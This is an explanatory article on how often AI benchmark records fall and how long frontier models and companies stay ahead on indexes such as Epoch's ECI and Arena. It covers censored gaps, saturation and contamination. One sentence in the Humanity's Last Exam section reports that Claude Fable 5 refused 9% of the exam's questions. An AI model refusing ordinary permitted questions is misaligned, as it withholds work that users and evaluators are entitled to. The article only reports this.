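# How often machine learning benchmark records are broken, and what sets the gaps between them

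## What counts as a new record, and how is the gap to the next one measured?

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It might consist of a thousand photographs to label or a few hundred programming problems, and the score is often the share that a system gets right. A leaderboard ranks systems by score. The best published score is the record, also called the "state of the art" or SOTA. A record stands until someone publishes a better score, and the gap is the interval between one record and the next.

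The terms "state of the art" and "benchmark" are both older than computing. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) traces the first to at least the eighteenth century, when writers on subjects such as navigation described "the present state of the art". Benchmarks were originally marks that surveyors carved into stable structures to record heights above sea level. By the 1960s computer buyers wanted standard test problems for comparing machines. Machine learning adopted the practice partly in response to criticism. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, dismissed speech recognition research as the work of "mad inventors", and over the next two decades the field moved to public datasets, held-out test data and automatic scoring. These conventions made results from different groups comparable, which is necessary for judging whether a result is a new record.

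In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) count any scored submission to a benchmark as an attempt. An attempt sets a record if its score is higher than every earlier score, or lower if the score measures errors. Ties do not count, and the first attempt is a record by convention. A benchmark can have several metrics, each with its own history of records. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,079 such histories from 654 benchmarks.

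### Records, leads and companies

How long the best result lasts depends a good deal on whether it is measured for a single benchmark, a model or a company.

On a single benchmark, the test doesn't change, and a published score normally doesn't either. The record may pass to a rival or to an improved version of the system that holds it.

A model's lead is how long it stays first on a leaderboard or on a composite index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A model's position on an index is a statistical estimate, so new data can reorder models already on it.

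A company's lead lasts as long as one of its models is in first place, so it continues when a newer model from the same company overtakes an older one. On the index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, four OpenAI models (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro) led one after another between April and November 2025. OpenAI therefore led for 216 days, although none of the four models led for more than 61.

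### Where the histories come from

**Papers with Code**, which was a public archive of benchmark results from research papers, is the main source for records set before the current generation of models. Meta shut it down in July 2025, when it had 9,327 leaderboards by the count in Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). Coursera notes that the old data are still public. In May 2026, a member of the open-source team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started a new site under the same name. The new site had about 3,000 evaluation results, according to *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026).

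The old archive is missing many records. Ott and colleagues took 20 benchmark datasets, sampled 365 of the 7,595 papers citing them, and found that 14 reported a record. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would report records, and Papers with Code had 95 of them, or roughly a third. Because this estimate rests on only 14 papers, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to just over a half. A missing record joins two gaps into one long one. It can also create a false record, when a later result beats the best score in the archive but not the missing one. Many benchmark histories are also short. Only 1,935 of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates, and it takes three records to make two complete gaps.

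**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** addresses a different problem. Most benchmarks saturate within months or years, meaning that the top scores get so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates systems. No single one can therefore track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

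score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. Because many models share benchmarks, fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The price is the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability.

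Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the scale covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Each refit can shift old scores slightly, which is enough to change which model leads. In July 2026, an analysis of leads in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) still had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in front, with 161.29 points against 161.00 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A later ranking, Epoch AI's *Models*, gives 163 points to an Anthropic model dated 9 June and 162 to the best OpenAI model dated 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 Pro was released. On the later figures, the OpenAI lead that seemed to be continuing in July had already ended on 9 June.

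**Arena**, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before learning their names (Arena, *How It Works*). A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often users will prefer one model to the other. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up. With that lead, it would be expected to win about 51 of every 100 votes between the two.

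A model's lead is specific to an index, because Arena and the ECI can rank the same models differently. On the ECI, GPT-5 is above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is above Claude Opus 4.1. Arena's November text leaderboard has these three models in the reverse order.

### A small example with two clocks

Suppose a new benchmark receives six scores between January and July, and someone looks at its history in December.

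| Attempt | Month | Score | New record? | Attempts until the next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | 60 | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | February | 58 | No | 1 |
| 3 | April | 63 | Yes | 3 |
| 4 | May | 62 | No | 2 |
| 5 | June | 61 | No | 1 |
| 6 | July | 70 | Yes | Unknown |

The records fall in January, April and July. Both closed gaps last three months on the calendar clock, which measures elapsed time. On the attempt clock, which counts submissions, the first gap is two attempts long and the second is three. The calendar alone would suggest that both records were equally hard to break, although the second took 50% more attempts.

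The same number of attempts can cover very different shares of a benchmark's history. Yin and Wang's data from Papers with Code cover 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks, or about 27 attempts per task. Their data from Kaggle, a site that runs data science competitions, have about 2,800 submissions per competition. A gap of ten attempts may therefore span a large part of an academic benchmark's history but very little of a Kaggle competition's.

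Measuring the gap between records by the number of attempts requires knowing about every attempt, which is rarely possible. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows developers to test several unreleased variants of a model and get the results privately. These tests are effectively attempts, but the public leaderboard omits them.

### The gap that has not ended

The record set in July still stands in December, so its gap is open. The gap has lasted five months so far, and its final length is unknown. Averaging only the closed gaps gives three months, which is too low because long gaps are more likely than short ones to be open when the data end, and so to be left out.

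Treating the open gap as if it had ended in December raises the average to 3⅔ months, which is still too low because five months is only the gap's minimum length. If the chance of a new record is the same every month, the standard estimate of the average gap is the whole observation period divided by the number of gaps that closed within it. Here that is 11 months divided by two, or 5.5 months. Two closed gaps are far too few for a reliable figure, but the example shows how much the open gap can matter.

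The result changes when gaps are measured in attempts rather than time. Nobody has submitted anything since July, so the open gap is zero attempts long. The same calculation then gives five attempts divided by two closed gaps, or 2.5, which is also the average of the closed gaps. The five months without a record reflect a lack of attempts and are not evidence that the benchmark has become harder to beat. Ott and colleagues make a related distinction for real benchmarks, where records may stall because the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling.

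The end of the data can also make a benchmark look disbanded when it is only between results. Ott and colleagues classed a benchmark as disbanded from the year its results stopped. The number of disbanded benchmarks was highest in 2021, which they attribute partly to their data ending soon afterwards.

### Why a random date lands in a long gap

The record standing on a randomly chosen date lasts longer, on average, than the average gap between records. If a benchmark has one gap of one month and another of 11 months, the average gap is six months. But a random date in that year has an 11 in 12 chance of falling in the long gap, so the expected length of the gap around it is (1 × 1 + 11 × 11) / 12, or just over ten months.

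The expected length of the gap containing a randomly chosen date is the mean gap plus the variance of the gaps divided by their mean. It equals the mean gap when all gaps are equal, and exceeds it by more as the gaps become more uneven. If records arrive at a constant rate, the gaps follow an exponential distribution and the expected length is twice the mean. The excess is larger if the gaps are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long gaps are far more common than in an exponential distribution.

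For example, GPT-4 ranked first on the ECI for 352 of the roughly 1,200 days from its release in March 2023 to the end of June 2026. Its lead was one of 18 in that period, but a day chosen at random has a 29% chance of falling within it.

Picking a random attempt has the same effect. In the small example, two of the five attempts with a known outcome belong to the gap of two and three belong to the gap of three, so the average gap around an attempt is 2.6, against a plain average of 2.5. Yin and Wang instead measure the wait from each attempt, record or not, to the next record, as in the last column of the table. Those waits average 1.8 attempts, less than the average gap, because most of them begin partway through a gap. Long gaps still count for more, since a gap of 100 attempts contributes 100 waits and a gap of two contributes two. A figure for these waits is therefore not a measure of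 the gaps between records.

### Which date to use

A result can have several dates: when a company announced it, when a paper reported it, when the model became available and when an independent evaluator scored it. Using evaluation dates instead of release dates changes the gaps if the delay from release to evaluation differs between results. The gap between two evaluations equals the gap between the releases, plus the second model's delay, minus the first's.

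Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* contains examples of such delays. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol joined the leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) on 13 July 2026 and the text leaderboard on 31 July. GPT-6 Astra joined them on 8 and 11 September, respectively. The gap between the two models is therefore 57 days on the agent leaderboard and 42 on the text leaderboard. Part of the delay comes from voting, because Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes. However, if a developer lets the public try a model early on Arena, a preliminary score may appear up to two weeks before general access.

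Dating models by announcement instead of release causes bigger shifts. Epoch AI lists two dates for OpenAI's o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model, and 16 April 2025, when it released the version that Epoch scored. For o1, the dates are 5 and 17 December 2024. By release date, o1 led the ECI for 98 days, until Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it in late March 2025. By announcement date, o3 would have ended that lead after 15 days. Release dates are safer because the April score may not describe the system that OpenAI had in December. But they can also be uncertain. Epoch AI elsewhere dates the Gemini model six days later, which would extend o1's lead to 104 days.

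Publication dates work for dating records on Papers with Code, where a new method and its score usually appear together, but they work poorly for commercial models, which academics may test long after release. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 18,574 papers, uses the ECI to measure how far the models in academic evaluations trail the best ones available.

The choice of date can change the number of records. Suppose the system that scored 70 in July had been on sale since March, but nobody had tested it until then. By release date, the records fall in January and March, and April's 63 is no longer a record. That leaves one closed gap of two months and an open gap of nine. Release dates also miss any period when a company uses a model internally before selling it. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI has no results for models deployed only internally, so its histories show when the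 public could use a better model, which may be well after a company first had one.

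## How often do records fall on a single benchmark?

On current benchmarks, a leading AI company beats its own best score about every three months. Records may fall more or less often, because a company can beat its own best score and still be behind a rival. Older benchmarks are harder to summarise, since most of their histories on Papers with Code contain only a few records.

### The older benchmarks

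Ott and colleagues extracted the records on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from a July 2022 export of Papers with Code. Their record curves run from 2008 to mid-2021. They inverted metrics such as error rates so that every curve would rise. For 87 metrics, the archive listed higher scores as better on some benchmarks and worse on others, so the researchers had to decide by hand which direction was correct.

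Ten points can be a large gain on one test and a small one on another. To compare benchmarks, they expressed each new record as a share of all the progress on its benchmark:

*rᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − *Rᵢ₋₁*) / (*M* − *A*)

Here *Rᵢ* is the new record, *Rᵢ₋₁* is the previous one, *A* is the first result and *M* is the last record in the data. For a benchmark with records of 60, 63 and 70, the relative improvements are 0.3 and 0.7. If someone later scores 80, they shrink to 0.15 and 0.35, so the values aren't final until the last record has been set. The improvements on a benchmark always add up to 1, so a benchmark whose record rose from 90% to 91% has the same total relative improvement as one whose record rose from 10% to 90%.

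The researchers then grouped the curves by shape, using only those with at least five entries over at least a year. Just 17% of the benchmarks had such a curve. A self-organising map, a type of neural network that puts similar curves together, sorted the 1,079 curves into three groups:

| Shape | Curves | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet (image classification) |
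| Early growth, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (recognising actions in video) |
| Stagnation, then a jump | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS |

These shapes reveal little about how long records stood, because the researchers scaled all the curves to the same height and length before grouping them. A two-year history and a ten-year one can therefore have the same shape. In the last group, which held more than a fifth of the curves, scores stayed flat or nearly flat before rising sharply, so a long gap is weak evidence that progress has ended. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on individual tasks was largely unpredictable.

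Most benchmarks had too few results for this kind of analysis. In both vision and language, nearly half had results from fewer than three dates. Researchers concentrated on a few benchmarks. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, also had few records per benchmark to work with when they tried to forecast records. Their sample from Papers with Code, which ends in November 2021, has 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, an average of fewer than four per benchmark. The most improved benchmark had only 14 successive records. By comparison, they found 1,731 records in just 25 categories of speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. The true benchmark histories are probably longer,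 because Papers with Code has only about a third of the records.

### Three months between a company's own bests

The best figures on timing for recent models come from an appendix to a simulation study, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Dave, Truong and colleagues simulated how AI companies, evaluators and customers respond to one another, and needed a realistic delay between published results. They used Epoch AI's data on eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Alibaba. For each developer and benchmark, they averaged the months between releases of models that raised the developer's best score. For example, if a company's best score rises in January, March and August, the gaps are two and five months, and the average is 3.5 months.

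The study began with 24 benchmarks and dropped four. Three of these (Aider-Polyglot, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2) had about four to six new entries a month, many of them variants of existing models or resubmissions by the public. The fourth, LiveBench, changes its questions over time. The study kept MMLU, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, three older tests where top models score close to the maximum, but ignored everything after the last overall record on each. It also left out any developer with fewer than two advances on a benchmark, since there was no gap to measure.

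The results for the remaining 20 benchmarks are similar across subjects:

| Area | Benchmarks | Median gap (months) | Weighted mean gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 3.05 | 3.71 |
| Reasoning | 4 | 2.47 | 2.97 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 3.03 | 3.43 |
| Coding | 3 | 3.07 | 3.22 |
| Agentic tasks | 4 | 3.25 | 3.85 |
| Safety | 1 | 2.50 | 3.11 |
| Composite (the ECI) | 1 | 3.28 | 3.47 |

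To get each median, Dave and colleagues found every developer's median gap in that area and took the middle value. The weighted mean gives more weight to developers and benchmarks with more advances. The safety figures are the least reliable because they come from one benchmark and three developers. The other areas' medians differ by less than a month, even though the tests range from school mathematics to operating a computer. This is probably because companies test each major new model on many benchmarks at once, so the gaps mostly reflect how often they release models.

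There is more variation between companies. These are the figures for the five that have had the most capable model at some point since 2023:

| Developer | Benchmarks | Advances | Median gap (months) | Mean gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 127 | 2.57 | 4.39 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 117 | 2.88 | 3.08 |
| xAI | 8 | 23 | 3.03 | 2.94 |
| Google | 17 | 74 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Meta | 9 | 47 | 4.75 | 5.21 |

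OpenAI has the shortest median gap, but its mean is much higher, which suggests that a few gaps were very long. Meta's figures are less comparable because its models appear on only nine of the benchmarks.

None of these numbers measures the gap between records. Suppose company A scores 50, 60 and 70 in January, April and July, and company B scores 55, 58 and 65 in February, May and August. Each company improves every three months, but the record falls in February, April and July, after gaps of one, two and three months. B's last two scores beat its own earlier scores but not A's best.

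The company figures put a rough limit on how often the five companies can set records, because every record is also a personal best for the company that sets it. If all five report results on a benchmark and improve at their average rates, one of them sets a personal best about every three weeks. Their records must be less frequent than that, because many personal bests still leave a company behind the leader.

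The method also makes typical gaps look too short, because it counts only gaps that have closed and, on the three saturated tests, excludes everything after the last overall record, when improvements may be rare. Leaving out the three busiest leaderboards probably makes gaps look longer. Three months is therefore a reasonable figure while companies are still making progress on a benchmark, but not for the benchmark's whole history.

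### What happens near the maximum score

As scores approach the maximum, the same rate of progress adds fewer points each year. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Kaliaperumal (2026) fitted a trend to 14 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The odds that a model solves a problem (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) grew about 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, a score of 50% rises to 85% after one year, 97% after two and 99.5% after three. The annual gain falls from 35 points to 12 and then to about two.

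Smaller gains do not necessarily mean longer gaps. Three models released within 24 days in July 2026, by Kaliaperumal's dates, scored 95.0%, 96.2% and 97.0% in independent tests, gains of about six problems and then about four. But at 97%, only 15 problems remain unsolved, so the record can fall at most 15 more times if every score is a whole number of problems.

Errors in the test also matter more as scores rise. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Software engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. These flaws can explain at most a third of the 250 failures of a model that scores 50%, but they could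 explain all the failures of a model that scores 84%.

Scores have risen above 84%, which is about the highest score a model could get without passing any flawed problems. A model that scores 97% must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed problems. One likely reason is contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions were in the models' training data. The audit found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned release notes for the software, including a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Newer models may also have become better at guessing what a test requires, but under either explanation, a record above 84% partly reflects something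 other than programming skill.

Error rates can also be exaggerated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives a rate of invalid questions as high as 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the chart behind this figure is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that were correctly flagged. On that reading, reviewers confirmed that 21 of those 50 questions were bad, which does not give the error rate for the whole test.

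### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation. On a stagnant benchmark, the differences between the top models are too small to be statistically reliable. On a saturated one, the models are also close to the highest score that the test allows. The researchers measured this with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

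*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*

The numerator of *R* is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores, and *SE* is the standard error of that difference. The closer the top five models' scores are, the higher the index. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers considered high. A benchmark reaches that level when its best and fifth-best scores are within about 0.6 standard errors of each other.

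The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in the formula with its square root. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, has about 12,000 questions but is treated as if it had about 110. In the AI Index's figures from early 2026, the best model scored 91.2% on it and the fifth-best 88.6%. The index for these scores is about 0.67 with the square root, just below the threshold, but practically zero with the full number of questions, because a difference of 2.6 points is large for such a long test. When the researchers used the full number for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

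The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the maximum. Five models that all score about 30% can get a high index, although a better model might easily score much higher.

Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The average index rose with age, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that accounted for other features, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. The effect of test size is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and thus a lower index.

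Researchers can also disagree about whether a particular benchmark is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues list BIG-Bench Hard among benchmarks that have resisted saturation, but Dave and colleagues treat it as saturated for the leading companies.

### How long benchmarks stay useful

Once a test no longer separates the best models, developers usually move to a harder one. Kaliaperumal estimates how long three well-known benchmarks remained useful:

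| Benchmark | What it tests | Useful life | Scores over time | Harder successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Language understanding | About two years | 80.5 (October 2018) to 88.5 (July 2019) | SuperGLUE |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | About four years | 43.9% (2020) to 91.8% (December 2024) | MMLU-Pro |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | Probably about two years | 49.0% (October 2024) to 97.0% (July 2026) | SWE-bench Pro |

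Kaliaperumal concludes that turnover has accelerated, but three benchmarks are too few to show that, and the oldest lasted about as long as the newest. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, also lasted only a short time. According to The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?*, it came out in August 2019, and systems from Google and Microsoft had beaten its human baseline by early 2021.

A benchmark's useful life also depends on what counts as its end. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and said in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. By that standard, the benchmark lasted 18 months, although its scores kept rising afterwards. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scores on that benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the problems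 were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

**Humanity's Last Exam** was meant to last longer than earlier tests. It has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences, and its creators included the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), says existing tests had become too easy, with models scoring over 90% on MMLU.

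Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, when the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored about 8%. They thought a score above 50% was plausible by the end of the year. This was slightly too optimistic, since the best score was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard that collects results, then had Claude Opus 4.6 in first place with 53.1%. A later version of the page had Claude Mythos Preview first with 64.7%. Its odds of a correct answer were about 20 times o1's.

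Record dates depend on whose results are used. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 set a new high of 53% in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions. That score would not have been a record on LLM Stats' later list. Combining the two sources would create false records and hide real ones.

HLE-Diamond, a refined successor with 1,000 questions, is already in use. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes it in the company's main index and now lists the original among its "legacy evaluations".

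### When nobody is trying any more

The last gap in a benchmark's history is hard to interpret because evaluators replace old tests. Once they stop running a test, its record stands, however easy it would be to beat. An MMLU history that ended with o1's 91.8% in December 2024 would show no new record for the next two years. In that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 8% to more than 60%. Models were clearly improving, so the gap on MMLU would not be evidence of the test's difficulty.

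Counting attempts would help show whether a record stands because it is hard to beat or because few have tried, but the available data often don't separate the two. Ott and colleagues classified benchmarks by year and put those with new results but no record in the same category as those with no new results. Akhtar and colleagues required reasonably current leaderboards, which excluded some neglected benchmarks such as BIG-Bench. Even so, they warn that many leaderboards omit recent models.

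If developers stop reporting scores on a benchmark too early, it can look as if it has reached its limit. This would have happened to SWE-bench Verified if everyone had followed OpenAI's recommendation in February 2026 to stop reporting scores. The record was then 80.9%, up only six points in six months, but testing continued, and five months later a model scored 97%.

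## How long does the best general-purpose model stay ahead?

Since early 2024, a new model has taken first place on the ECI about every seven weeks. A single company takes about three months to beat its own best score, so competition between companies accounts for much of the pace.

The seven-week figure comes from an analysis that Epoch AI published in July 2026. It covers models released since 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. A lead lasts from the release of one record-setting model to the release of the next, and any increase over the best earlier score counts as a record, even one within the margin of error. The analysis uses current scores, not those available at the time, so it shows in hindsight which model was ahead.

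GPT-4's 352-day lead ended when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. No later lead has been even a third as long:

| Model | Took the lead | Days in front |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 58 |

Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 leaders between its release and June 2026, and their median lead was about seven weeks. The mean was almost the same: the first and last of the 17 came out 784 days apart, with 16 gaps between them, or 49 days per gap. Including GPT-4 raises the mean to 67 days but barely changes the median.

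GPT-4's actual lead may have been shorter. Epoch AI's data include the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, released on 6 November 2023, but no ECI score for it. The April 2024 version scored 127.57, compared with 125.82 for GPT-4. If the November version was better than GPT-4, GPT-4 led for 237 days, still more than twice as long as o1. It is also unclear how unusual such a long lead was, because the public index has no scores for models from before 2023. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that any of those models led for as long, but its scores for them are provisional and very uncertain.

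### The leaders since July

On Epoch's later scores, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 47 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

The next known leader was Claude Fable 5.1. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) dates its release to 2 September, so Fable 5 led for 85 days if nothing else overtook it over the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol probably did not overtake it, since *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Sol 162 points, one less than Fable 5 has in Epoch's later ranking.

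Fable 5.1 led for only a day. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), and by Lee's figures it scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. In October, Epoch AI ranked Claude Opus 5.5 joint first with Astra. This tie did not end Astra's lead, and in November Epoch AI estimated a 72% probability that Astra was the more capable of the two.

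Astra's lead ended on 9 November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 174 to Astra's 169. Astra had led for 67 days, unless Opus 5.5 edged ahead during that time.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes them as the top two models on the ECI. Fable 5.2 therefore either lost the lead after about eight days or still held it in early December.

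These releases leave the mean lead unchanged at 49 days. There were 20 completed leads in the 984 days between 29 February 2024 and 9 November 2026. If one more model led briefly during the summer or autumn, the mean would be 47 days.

### Do bigger improvements last longer?

A model that beats the previous leader by a wide margin should be harder to overtake. Epoch's July data allow a rough test for the leaders from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. In the table below, the step is a model's score minus the previous leader's. The last column shows how long a gain of that size would take at the average rate of about 16 points a year.

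| Leader | Released | Score | Step (points) | Lead (days) | Step at average pace (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | Under 2.9 | 61 | Under 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 | 0.48 | 42 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 | 2.95 | 23 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | 1.29 | 56 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 1.13 | 28 | 26 |
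| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 | 2.06 | 49 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 | 3.38 | Open in July | 77 |

GPT-5 beat its predecessor, o3-pro, by at most 2.90 points, because o3-pro must have scored between o3's 147.10 and GPT-5's 150.00. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the previous leader but scored 0.3 points less than GPT-5.3 Codex.

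Larger improvements did not lead to longer leads in this period. Among models whose lead had ended, Gemini 3 Pro made the largest improvement over the previous leader and had the shortest lead. GPT-5 Pro improved on GPT-5 by less than half a point and stayed in front for six weeks. Across the five completed leads for which the exact improvement is known, the correlation between size of improvement and length of lead is −0.39. This is not statistically significant, since with only five cases the correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction.

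When 2024 is included, larger steps go with longer leads. The correlation is about 0.7 across the 13 leads since February 2024 with a step that can be calculated from Epoch's scores. Without o1-mini and o1, it is about −0.2. Those two models made the largest steps in the data and had the two longest leads since GPT-4. o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points, and o1 beat o1-mini by another 6.2. A six-point step may well lengthen a lead, but the evidence is two models from the same company, released three months apart. For steps of up to three points, the size of the step is a poor predictor of the length of the lead.

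One likely reason is that a rival's next model is usually well under way before the current leader comes out. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, too soon to have developed it in response. How long Gemini 3 Pro led depended mostly on when OpenAI's model was ready and whether it was good enough to take the lead.

The size of each step is also less certain than its date. In the scores used for Epoch AI's analysis of open-weight models, GPT-5.5 Pro is 1.6 points above GPT-5.4 Pro, about half the step in the July data. Those scores also put Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February 2026, above GPT-5.3 Codex, which would add a leader and split the 28-day gap into two 14-day gaps.

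### Why the average is about seven weeks

Although individual steps and leads are only loosely related, their averages are tied together by arithmetic:

average gap = average step / slope

The slope is the number of points the best score gains per year. The gaps between leaders add up to the time elapsed, and the steps add up to the total rise in the score. Dividing both totals by the number of gaps gives the averages, so the slope equals the average step divided by the average gap.

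From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the best score rose by 34.4 points in 784 days, or about 16 points a year. It rose in 16 steps averaging 2.15 points, and at that rate a step takes 49 days on average.

The equation shows that leads can become shorter either because progress speeds up or because companies release the same progress in smaller pieces. If a company replaces one four-point release a year with two two-point releases, and no rival takes the lead, the average lead halves even though the models improve at the same rate. The equation holds for any series of records, so it doesn't explain by itself why leads became shorter.

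GPT-4 kept its lead for a long time because the best score hardly rose after its release. Claude 3 Opus, which ended the lead, scored only one point higher. At the later pace of 16 points a year, a one-point gain would have taken less than a month. Progress sped up during 2024, which explains part of the fall in lead times.

The number of leads also depends on how large an improvement must be to count. The 259 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro contain six gaps, averaging 43 days. If a new leader had to beat the old one by at least two points, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro would drop out, leaving four gaps averaging 65 days. A buyer who switches models only for a noticeable improvement would therefore have switched less often than every seven weeks.

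Progress has averaged 16 points a year, so Fable 5.2's five-point improvement over Astra equals nearly four months of progress. Gemini 3 Pro's improvement equaled more than two months of progress, but its lead lasted just over three weeks.

### Companies stay ahead for longer than models

About half of the lead changes since February 2024 were between two models from the same company. Combining consecutive leaders from one company gives a much shorter list:

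| Company | Took the lead | Days in front | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
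| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 86 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 67 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Uncertain | Claude Fable 5.2 |

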